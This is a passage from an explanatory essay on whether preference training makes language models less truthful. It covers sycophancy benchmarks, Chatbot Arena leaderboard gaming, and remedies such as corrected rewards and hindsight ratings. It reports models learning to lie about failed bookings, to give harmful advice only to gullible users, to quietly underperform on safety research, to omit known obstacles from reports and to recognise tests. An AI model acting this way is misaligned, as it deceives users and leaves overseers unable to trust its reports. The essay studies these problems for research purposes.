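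| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Endorse even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Problematic behaviour also increased in several Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

The booking setting is the clearest case of a model not reporting what it has reason to believe. The booking software returned an error that was visible to the model but not the user, yet the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. Lang and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of concealment when raters see only part of what happened.

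At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This was least realistic in the therapy setting, because many real people would value difficult advice, so Williams and colleagues made most of those users independent-minded and only a minority easy to influence. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave harmful advice almost only to them. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers left out such hints and the two groups differed in other ways.

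A small minority can have this effect because the model can treat users differently. Suppose harmful advice raises the rating by 1 point with an easily influenced user and lowers it by 1 point with anyone else. Giving it to everyone would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, while giving it only to the 2% who are easily influenced would raise the average by 0.02 points. The gain is tiny, but no lower ratings offset it, because the other 98% never see the harmful advice. Shapira and colleagues' formula is consistent with this. It gives the best mix of answers for each prompt separately, so if the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, the number of such users makes no difference.

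Standard tests mostly missed the change. Williams and colleagues ran Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a toxic-language test on the trained models, and the scores often barely changed. The model trained with 2% of its users easily influenced scored no differently from the original model. A pre-launch sycophancy test of the kind OpenAI promised could therefore miss behaviour that only certain users trigger.

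The researchers tried two remedies. They first mixed in examples from safety datasets, using as much as 75% safety data in training. In the therapy setting this barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. They then had GPT-4o mini remove conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful.

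When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered, it almost always justified the harmful advice as being good for the user. The training had not included any written reasoning, so the model had not learned these justifications directly. The model may treat them as true, or they may have little to do with how it chose its answer.

No real people took part, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The experiment shows that training on ratings can produce this kind of targeting, but it doesn't measure how common the targeting is in commercial chatbots, whose developers also use other reward signals. Targeting is less likely when the ratings come from paid annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will rate its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

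### Chatbot Arena as a target

Developers also use ratings to compare finished models, most visibly on Chatbot Arena, which hides the models' names until visitors have voted. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the time. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to aim for it, even though voters reward answers that validate them as well as answers that are good.

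Meta's Llama 4 Maverick entered the leaderboard in second place when the company announced it in April 2025. But The Verge reported that the version on the leaderboard was an experimental one that Meta had optimised for conversation, and that the public could not download it. Its answers tended to be long, enthusiastic and full of emojis. The arena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to appeal to voters. They published more than 2,000 of its comparisons, changed their rules and added the downloadable version, which ranked about 30 places lower. The difference suggests that tuning a model for conversation can greatly improve its position, though the rankings do not show which version was more accurate.

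The organisers had already tried to separate style from substance. In August 2024 they introduced "style control", which adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds that A beats B = score(A) − score(B) + γ × (difference in style)

Style here means an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists. The calculation estimates γ, the effect of style, from the votes. Suppose a model beats an equally good rival 60% of the time only because it writes longer answers. The log-odds of 60% are 0.41, and if the style term accounts for all of that, the two models get the same adjusted score. The adjustment covers only features that a program can count, so it doesn't remove the advantage an answer gains from a compliment or a confidently stated error. It may also penalise answers that are longer because they contain more useful information.

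A few weeks after the Maverick episode, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of how the leaderboard worked. They analysed about 2 million comparisons and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The scores of these private versions are not public, so it is unclear how much they influenced Meta's choice. If a company picks the highest-scoring version, it is applying best-of-N selection to whole models, with voters' preferences as the reward.

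The winning score in such a selection may reflect both luck and voters' tastes. To estimate the role of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap could easily arise by chance. With errors of that size, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059. Chance could explain some of that gap too.

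The paper's simulations suggest a bigger advantage, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20.

The arena's organisers replied that the paper contained factual errors and that they publish scores only for models that companies release. They also rejected the simulations, comparing the argument to a complaint that the best shooter in a basketball league scores above the league's average. If the versions really differ, they argued, the one with the highest score may deserve it. Luck should also matter less as new votes come in after the release. But a version that won because it suited voters' tastes will keep winning votes, whether voters like its accuracy or its manner. The organisers' reply therefore supports the leaderboard as a measure of what voters prefer, but leaves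 open how well those preferences track truth.

Companies can also train on the prompts that visitors submit. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the arena's data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks showed limited benefit. This could mean that the model learned to please voters, or only that it learned to handle the kinds of request they make. The paper acknowledges that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

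### Developers' own tests, 2025 to 2026

The companies' published results since then do not show a general decline in honesty. In August 2025, OpenAI said that its new model, GPT-5, was substantially less prone to sycophancy and hallucination. Anthropic tested several kinds of honesty in Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. The table gives figures from Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary of those results, *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

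| Test | Best earlier Claude model | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to hard factual questions (100Q-Hard) | about 41% | 60.1% |
| Avoiding invention when needed context is missing | 80.8% | 93.8% |
| Honesty about false premises in a question | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 95.4% | 95.4% |

MASK first establishes what a model treats as true, then checks whether the model contradicts it when the prompt gives it an incentive to lie. The new model had far more factual knowledge than its predecessors, but it was no more honest under pressure and still mishandled a fifth of the false premises. The comparison can't isolate the effect of preference training because the models differ in many other ways. Developers choose their own tests and change them over time, so no continuous public record goes back to the GPT-4o update.

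By late 2026, models often worked on their own for long periods, and several reported problems concerned how they described that work. In September, OpenAI abandoned its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, the model sometimes acted without asking permission and failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done.

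The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that OpenAI had found a related problem in GPT-6 Astra, which was already in use. The model sometimes did less than researchers had asked and did not tell them, particularly on AI safety research. The difference between safety research and other research grew during reinforcement learning, and one of the automated graders used in training tended to score quietly doing less above openly refusing. Such scoring could teach a model concealment, but OpenAI could not establish that the grader was the cause. It considered excessive caution about safety research the simplest explanation.

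OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that both models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

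The cause of the omissions is not established. If graders could not see that a file was missing, they may have preferred reports that did not mention it, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error. But OpenAI says the new models use fewer output tokens, and a model that has learned to be brief may leave out obstacles along with other details. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, describes the omitted obstacles as "known", so it is less likely that the models were unaware of them.

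Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was also released in November. In exercises with biology experts, it overestimated the originality of small variations on existing work, according to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Ratings could encourage this error because researchers may enjoy hearing that their ideas are new, but the quoted passages do not trace it to any stage of training.

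Test results are also becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card reports more of these signs in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that suspicions of being tested appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which share the same underlying model, than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave in real use.

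## Is preference training the main cause of untruthful answers?

Outsiders usually can't tell which stage of training made a commercial model sycophantic or dishonest, but they can for a few open models whose developers publish versions saved after each stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues compared three such models in *Don't Blame The Preferences* and found that most of the sycophancy was already present before preference training. The study is weaker evidence about human ratings than its title suggests, because AI models supplied the preferences for all three. Many ordinary false answers also have causes that involve no raters. Preference training is therefore probably not the main cause of untruthful answers overall, although it can matter a great deal for particular models and kinds of error.

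### Sycophancy at each stage

Yang and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B on three benchmarks:

- SycEval poses mathematical and medical questions, then objects to the model's answer and argues for another, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
- In an opinion test from Anthropic, users describe their background and views, then ask the model to take a side on philosophy, politics or language research. The score is how often it sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
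- ELEPHANT covers personal advice. The score reflects how often the model validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the problem.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
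| Opinion test | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered it in four, and left it unchanged in one. The average change across all nine was only +0.3 points.

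The 92% figure can understate the importance of preference training, because even the base models scored well above zero. On the opinion test, Tülu 3 gained 12.7 points during SFT and another 7.2 during preference training, so preference training accounted for more than a third of the combined rise. OLMo 3's largest increase after SFT was 11.7 points on the same test, and it came after preference training, in the final stage of reinforcement learning.

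Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Part of ELEPHANT uses posts by Reddit users whom other forum members had judged to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of OLMo 3's replies that emotionally validated these posters from 74.0% to 87.6%, but lowered the share that accepted their framing from 87.7% to 70.5%.

Huang and Cai (2026) found in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* that preference training can change which questions a model yields to users on. They followed 30 models through 741 saved versions. The researchers gave each version a short moral story and a verdict written as if it were the model's own answer, followed by a user's disagreement. Most models already yielded to users before post-training, and later training changed the average rate of yielding by a median of 11 points, up or down.

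The questions on which a model yielded changed much more. Huang and Cai tried to predict the final model's pattern from earlier versions, after accounting for how each version answered without pressure. For the standard chat version of OLMo 3 7B, using the SFT version reduced the remaining prediction error by 53%, and using the DPO version reduced it by 92%. For the version that reasons before answering, using the SFT version alone reduced it by 89%. Preference training can thus change which questions a model is sycophantic on while barely changing the average, but the size of this effect depends on the training recipe.

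### Agreeing with an opinion and giving up a fact

Of Yang and colleagues' three benchmarks, only SycEval checks answers against known facts. The other two measure siding with a user's politics and expressing sympathy, neither of which is a false statement. On SycEval, preference training made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 more resistant to pressure and OLMo 3 slightly less resistant, by 3.3 points.

Blank and colleagues measured a far larger effect in OLMo 3, whose rate of giving up correct answers rose from 12% to 32% after DPO. The kind of objection may explain part of the difference. In their main test, the user objected without naming an alternative, for example by asking "Are you sure?", whereas in SycEval the user argues for a specific wrong answer. Every model they tested gave in more often when the user named a wrong answer. OLMo 3's SycEval score also had less room to increase because it was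 already 60.5% after SFT.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, also found that suggesting an answer to a model and doubting its answer have different effects. They tested 13 versions of models from five training paths on multiple-choice questions. Every base model already favoured an answer that the prompt attributed to somebody, and favoured it more if that person was a professor rather than a stranger who is usually wrong. This deference comes from learning to predict text. But when the user only doubted an answer the model had already given, the base models mostly kept it, while every later version gave in more often. In Tülu 3, giving in was most common after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, it increased at every stage.

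Yao and colleagues also explain why a count of changed answers can mislead. A model switches to a suggested answer only if the suggestion outweighs its own answer's lead, measured in log-odds. Suppose the right answer leads by 1 before post-training and by 4 afterwards, while a user's suggestion is worth 1.5 before and 3 afterwards. The base model switches and the trained model does not, even though the suggestion now carries twice the weight. In their tests, post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large. A larger lead helps a model resist bad suggestions but also makes it harder to correct when it is wrong.

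### What the training data contain

Yang and colleagues next looked for sycophancy in the training data. They recorded each final model's internal activity as it processed answers that agreed or disagreed with a user, and took the average difference between the two as a "sycophancy direction". Strengthening this direction raised sycophancy scores on a 100-point scale by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly samples of training data activated the direction, setting the average for each model's training data to zero.

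| | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of SFT data | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Average score of preference data | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Chosen answers minus rejected answers | +0.025 | +0.020 | +0.021 |
| SFT examples seen per preference pair | 43 | 17 | 7 |

The SFT and preference data had similar average scores, but the models were trained on far more SFT examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT probably exposes models to more sycophancy than preference training does.

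The number of examples is a poor guide to their influence, however, because DPO trains on the difference between two answers, and the chosen answers scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models. That gap was almost the same for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. (The averages of 0.066 and 0.001 describe all of their preference data, not the gap.) The measure therefore can't explain why DPO made OLMo 3 give in more often and Tülu 3 less often, as Blank and colleagues found.

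The direction may also measure things other than sycophancy. The three highest-scoring datasets for OLMo 3 contained mathematics problems and Python exercises, which offer few opportunities for flattery. Yang and colleagues noticed that high-scoring examples tended to contain named characters and cheerful words such as "glad", so the scores may partly reflect tone.

### Whose preferences were they?

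None of the nine comparisons tested training on human ratings. *Tulu 3* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one.

This method gives truth an explicit weight. Suppose a candid answer gets 3 for helpfulness, 4 for instruction-following and 5 for each of the other two, while a pleasing but false answer gets 5, 5, 3 and 2. The candid answer has the higher average, 4.25 to 3.75, but a rater who considered only helpfulness would have picked the false one.

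About half of OLMo 3's pairs came from the two Qwen models in Blank and colleagues' experiment. For most of the rest, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. *Olmo 3* (2025) adds that the developers tried to counter the usual bias towards long answers. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes combining Tülu 3's preference data with more pairs from the same two Qwen models.

AI judges may share many human preferences. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports that an LLM judge agreed with each of two people about as often as the two agreed with each other, based on 50 comparisons for each of two tasks. But a judge could match people's overall choices and still weigh truth differently, for example because it catches factual errors that they don't know enough to notice.

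A judge model can also pass on its own preferences. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o and Tülu 3's base model favoured different brands, DPO moved Tülu 3's choices 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand, although the training data hardly mentioned brands. If human ratings had made GPT-4o more agreeable, some of that agreeableness could have reached Tülu 3 in the same way, but nobody has measured whether it did.

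Preferences may also have influenced the models through SFT. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other AI models, which had already been through preference training, wrote a sizeable part of the SFT examples. Hugging Face, for instance, used Qwen3-32B to write some of SmolLM3's examples. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, OLMo 3 gave in more often after being trained only to imitate the chosen answers in its preference data, about half of which Qwen3-32B had written. Comparing models before and after the preference stage therefore can't show what they would be like without any influence from ratings.

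In a preliminary check on human preferences, Yang and colleagues used the sycophancy direction to score 1,000 pairs of human-written Reddit replies. The reply that readers preferred scored higher in only 52% to 53% of pairs. This suggests that those readers had little preference for sycophancy, but the check has the same weaknesses as the direction, and nobody trained a model on the replies.

### Falsehoods without raters

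A model that predicts text well will reproduce the mistakes people commonly write. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA to measure this, with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition. They tested models that had not been trained on preferences. The best, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, probably because they had learned the popular misconceptions more thoroughly.

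Later TruthfulQA scores are harder to interpret because some training data included questions from the test. *Tulu 3* mentions using a version of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, without its TruthfulQA questions. Models trained on the original version may have seen those questions before being tested on them.

Falsehoods can arise even when the training text contains none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that good text predictors should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument by comparing two tasks: generating a true statement and recognising one. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. A model can sort them by treating any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability as true. Kalai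 and colleagues prove that

share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − corrections

The corrections are small when false statements far outnumber true ones and the model is well calibrated. In that case, a model that makes mistakes on 10% of statements when sorting them into true and false will generate falsehoods at least about 20% of the time. Birthdays are an example, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects people to dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

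Post-training could prevent many of these errors by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading discourages this. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

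A penalty for errors changes the incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and "I don't know" earns 0, a model that is right with probability p can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only when p is above k/(1 + k). With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 3/4, or 75%. A model that is 60% sure would expect 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points and should decline to answer, while one that is 80% sure would expect 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points and should answer. With no penalty, even a 1% chance is worth taking.

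The calculation shows that models have an incentive to guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in real models comes from that incentive. Ratings can add to it. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess at a birthday earns credit only when it is correct, but a rater who can't check the date and finds "I don't know" unhelpful may reward the guess whether or not it is correct.

Training for a pleasant manner can also make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) reports this effect in models trained on answers rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions called for reassurance, validation of the user's feelings and the tone of a trusted friend. They also required every factual detail to stay the same and allowed few additions, so false facts in the training examples are an unlikely cause. The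 models may have learned from the tone alone to prioritize reassurance over correction.

No one rated any answers in that training. But raters tend to prefer empathetic answers, so preference training could make a model warmer and less accurate even if raters never preferred a false answer to a true one.

### When preference training makes answers truer

Preference training has also made models more truthful, starting with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising a supplied text, it invented information in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

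The results for the separate stages are more mixed. SFT alone had not improved the TruthfulQA score, so the gain came with RLHF. But the SFT model produced less invented information than the model that had also been through RLHF. The same ratings thus seem to have reduced one kind of falsehood and increased another.

GPT-4's TruthfulQA score also rose sharply after RLHF. In their review of earlier research, Kalai and colleagues say that RLHF, DPO and training on AI feedback have all reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

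Misconceptions are a favourable case for preference training. The base model's training data usually includes the correction as well as the myth, so some of the model's answers are already right and preference training can make them more common. Many raters also know the correction or can find it quickly. With an obscure birthday, the model may never produce the right date, and a rater who doesn't look it up can't tell whether a date is right. The best available answer is then an admission of ignorance, which raters tend to mark down.

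Raters are therefore most likely to improve accuracy when they can recognise the truth and are told to value it. OpenAI's instructions to its contractors covered truthfulness, and half of the ratings that GPT-4o gave for Tülu 3 concerned honesty or truthfulness. Chandna and colleagues' rerun of the reading experiment showed that access to the relevant material also matters.

### How much can we attribute to ratings?

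To isolate the effect of human ratings, researchers would have to compare training runs that differ only in those ratings. Yang and colleagues' comparison isolates one stage of training in three small models, using labels from AI. It is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic before that stage and that mitigation has to start earlier. It doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy, because the developers did not use them at that stage, and human ratings may have shaped the models that wrote the SFT data.

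Studies of raters' choices show what people reward, including a slight preference for unwarranted agreement in Meta's analysis, but not how far training will push a model in that direction. The theory of amplification links raters' preferences to the effect of training only under ideal conditions. The GPT-4o update involved a real product and real users, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so the effect of any one change is hard to isolate.

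Wen and colleagues came closer to a clean comparison by training the same models on either a proxy for approval or actual correctness. Only training on correctness made the answers more accurate. But their proxies represented raters who can check very little.

Base models already repeat common misconceptions and invent facts, so ratings can explain at most why these errors persist or become more convincing. For a direct test, researchers could start with one model trained on human-written SFT examples and train three copies of it on identical pairs of answers. One copy would use labels from ordinary users, another from expert fact-checkers and the third from an AI judge. Researchers would then compare how often each copy made factual errors and gave in to mistaken users.

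## What can keep truth in the objective?

Developers can try to protect truth without first working out how much harm ratings do. They can correct the ratings, reward truth directly, help raters see more, or optimise less. Each remedy replaces the original proxy objective with a new one, which a model can also learn to exploit.

### Penalising agreement with false beliefs

Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest change to the reward that stops RLHF from making a model more sycophantic. When a user states a false belief, the reward becomes

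corrected reward = r − λA

where r is the original reward and A is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The size of the penalty is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

or zero if this is negative. As before, β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting answers. Many possible models agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model does. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all these, the corrected reward produces the one closest to the result of ordinary RLHF, so the penalty disturbs the other effects of training as little as possible.

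If every agreeing answer scores 1 and every correction scores 0, λ is 1, which cancels the difference. When scores vary within either kind of answer, λ depends on the pressure β. In an earlier example, every correction scored 1, one in a hundred agreeing answers scored 5, and the rest scored 0. At β = 0.5, λ is zero because training already makes agreement rarer. At β = 2, λ is 1.70, although corrections still have the higher average score.

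The penalty only prevents agreement with false beliefs from increasing, so a model that agreed with a false belief 20% of the time before training will still do so afterwards. Calculating λ separately for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. They did not test the penalty in training, but they cite a 2024 study in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward, which made the answers chosen by best-of-N sampling less sycophantic.

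Penalizing a model for agreeing with users' false beliefs is difficult because agreement is hard to detect. An LLM judge, a small classifier or a probe of the model's internal activity could detect it, but users often imply their beliefs, and a neutral reply can look much like a mild endorsement. A model trained against the detector may also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses. Wei and colleagues' penalty for fabricated evidence had a similar weakness, since it depended on an auditor to spot the fabrications. The developer also has to know which beliefs are false. If the penalty applied to every belief, the model would lose reward for agreeing with users who are right.

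### Ratings given with hindsight

Liang and colleagues also trained their shopping assistants on ratings given with hindsight instead of straight after the conversation. The simulated customer decided what to buy, and a language model then simulated the outcome, such as whether the new television had an 8K screen. The customer rated the assistant only after learning this outcome, so a false claim about the screen could lower the assistant's rating.

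The method works because the assistant can raise a customer's expectations but can't change the television. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. The assistant then gains nothing by creating false hopes.

Their study with 200 people compared the two kinds of training in ten scenarios, using replies that the models had written in advance:

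| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally at first, so the hindsight version lost very little approval by being honest. The benefit also extended beyond shopping. The average TrustLLM score for avoiding fabricated content rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training.

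Shopping suits this method unusually well because the outcome is quick, clear and already recorded in a product list. The consequences of medical or financial advice may take years to appear and depend partly on luck. Users may never notice any consequences of a false statement about history. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of cause and effect.

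The new proxy is the rater's satisfaction with the outcomes they see, so training still does not penalize errors that have no visible consequence. In the human study, for example, people who bought nothing received no further information, so they would not have found out if a false claim had put them off a suitable product.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Another approach removes raters altogether. In August 2026, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, adapted the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys whose answers nobody can check. The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, and each time it also predicts how common each answer will be. The reward for a response is

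ln(actual share of its answer / predicted share of its answer) − error in its own prediction

The predicted share is the geometric mean of all 64 predictions, and the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual shares and the response's own prediction.

Suppose a user insists that a false statement is true. The model answers "false" in 70% of its responses and "true" in 30%, and in every response it predicts a split of 60% to 40%. "False" is more common than predicted and scores ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.15, while "true" is less common than predicted and scores ln(0.3/0.4) = −0.29. Every response loses the same 0.02 for the error in its prediction, so "false" still scores higher and training makes it more likely.

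This favours honest answers because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than others do. An answer that only repeats the user's view contains no such evidence. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that, in a large enough group, a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one, assuming the model's responses behave like the rational respondents in Prelec's theory.

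In a test of 100 questions, SmolLM3 3B changed its answer under pressure from the user 23% of the time before training and 4% afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, while its accuracy without pressure fell by two percentage points.

The method also failed in several ways:

- When the researchers left prediction error out of the reward, the model began giving the same answer to every question. Such a model never gives in to the user, so its sycophancy score looks excellent, but it is right only half the time. The same thing happened to another model, Phi-3, even with the full reward. The researchers rescued that run by choosing an earlier version, using the correct answers that the method is supposed to do without.
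- Three of the five models they tried showed little change on the true-or-false test. (One of them, Qwen3, was not very sycophantic to begin with.)
- The method used about 80 times as much computation as fine-tuning on labelled examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. That simpler method reduced changed answers to 1%.

The theory also doesn't fully explain the results. Rewarding accurate predictions alone worked almost as well, even though this reward ignores which answer the model gives. A related scoring rule with a stronger guarantee of honesty in small groups made the model change its answer 11 points more often.

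Even when it works, this reward promotes honesty rather than truthfulness. It favours the answer that the model's knowledge best supports, so a model that has learned a misconception will keep repeating it.

### Answers that a program can check

For mathematics and code, developers can often train a model without using approval as the reward at all. A program checks the result and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a persuasive explanation does not increase the reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way, and its accuracy on mathematics rose from 56.1% to 72.9%. Following other recent work, they did not penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Omitting that penalty would be risky with a learned reward model.

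The check is still a proxy, and a weak check can fail as badly as a rating. Wen and colleagues' programming model, for example, learned to pass two easy tests without its programs becoming more correct.

Most questions have no such check. An answer to "Who was Marie Curie?" may contain 30 claims, and no program can reliably verify them all. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) add that LLM judges are unreliable here because they also make up facts. Checking by hand costs about $4 per answer, according to an estimate the paper cites.

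Training a model to be accurate on checkable tasks does not necessarily make its other answers accurate. Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which developers had trained heavily on mathematics and code, with similar models that lacked this training. On six sets of open-ended questions, evidence supported 44.7% of the claims made by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. The figures were 38.3% for the reasoning model QwQ 32B and 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers neglected factual accuracy in the reasoning training, but they did not isolate the effect of that training.

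### Scoring long answers claim by claim

Some researchers reward factual accuracy by splitting a long answer into separate claims and looking for evidence for each one. The usual measure is precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) traces the early versions of this approach. In 2024, Tian and colleagues used an automatic fact-checker called FActScore to build preference pairs, then trained language models on them with DPO.

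FLAME, another method from 2024, changed SFT as well. When a prompt asked for facts, the model learned from its own answers instead of text written by others, because imitating facts it doesn't know can teach it to make things up. DPO then favoured answers with higher precision on factual prompts and answers that followed instructions better on other prompts.

The easiest way to raise precision is to say less. An answer with one correct claim has a precision of 100%, while an answer with 50 claims will probably include a mistake. Chen and colleagues at Meta saw this when they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on its most precise answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. They therefore matched each pair of answers by length before using DPO, so that the model would not simply learn to be brief.

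For reinforcement learning, they used a reward with three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × W

Here T is the number of claims, and F is the number of those claims that a web search supports. W is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The first term is roughly precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and helpful.

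The choice of weights can change which answer scores higher. If we leave out the judge, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, gets 10/11 + λ × ln 11. An answer with 50 claims, 40 of them supported, gets 40/51 + λ × ln 41. With λ at 0.01, the shorter answer scores higher, 0.93 to 0.82. With λ at 0.1, the longer one does, 1.16 to 1.15, despite its ten unsupported claims.

Chen and colleagues trained the model with different versions of the reward. A second judge, GPT-4o, compared the results with the original model's answers:

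| What the reward included | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
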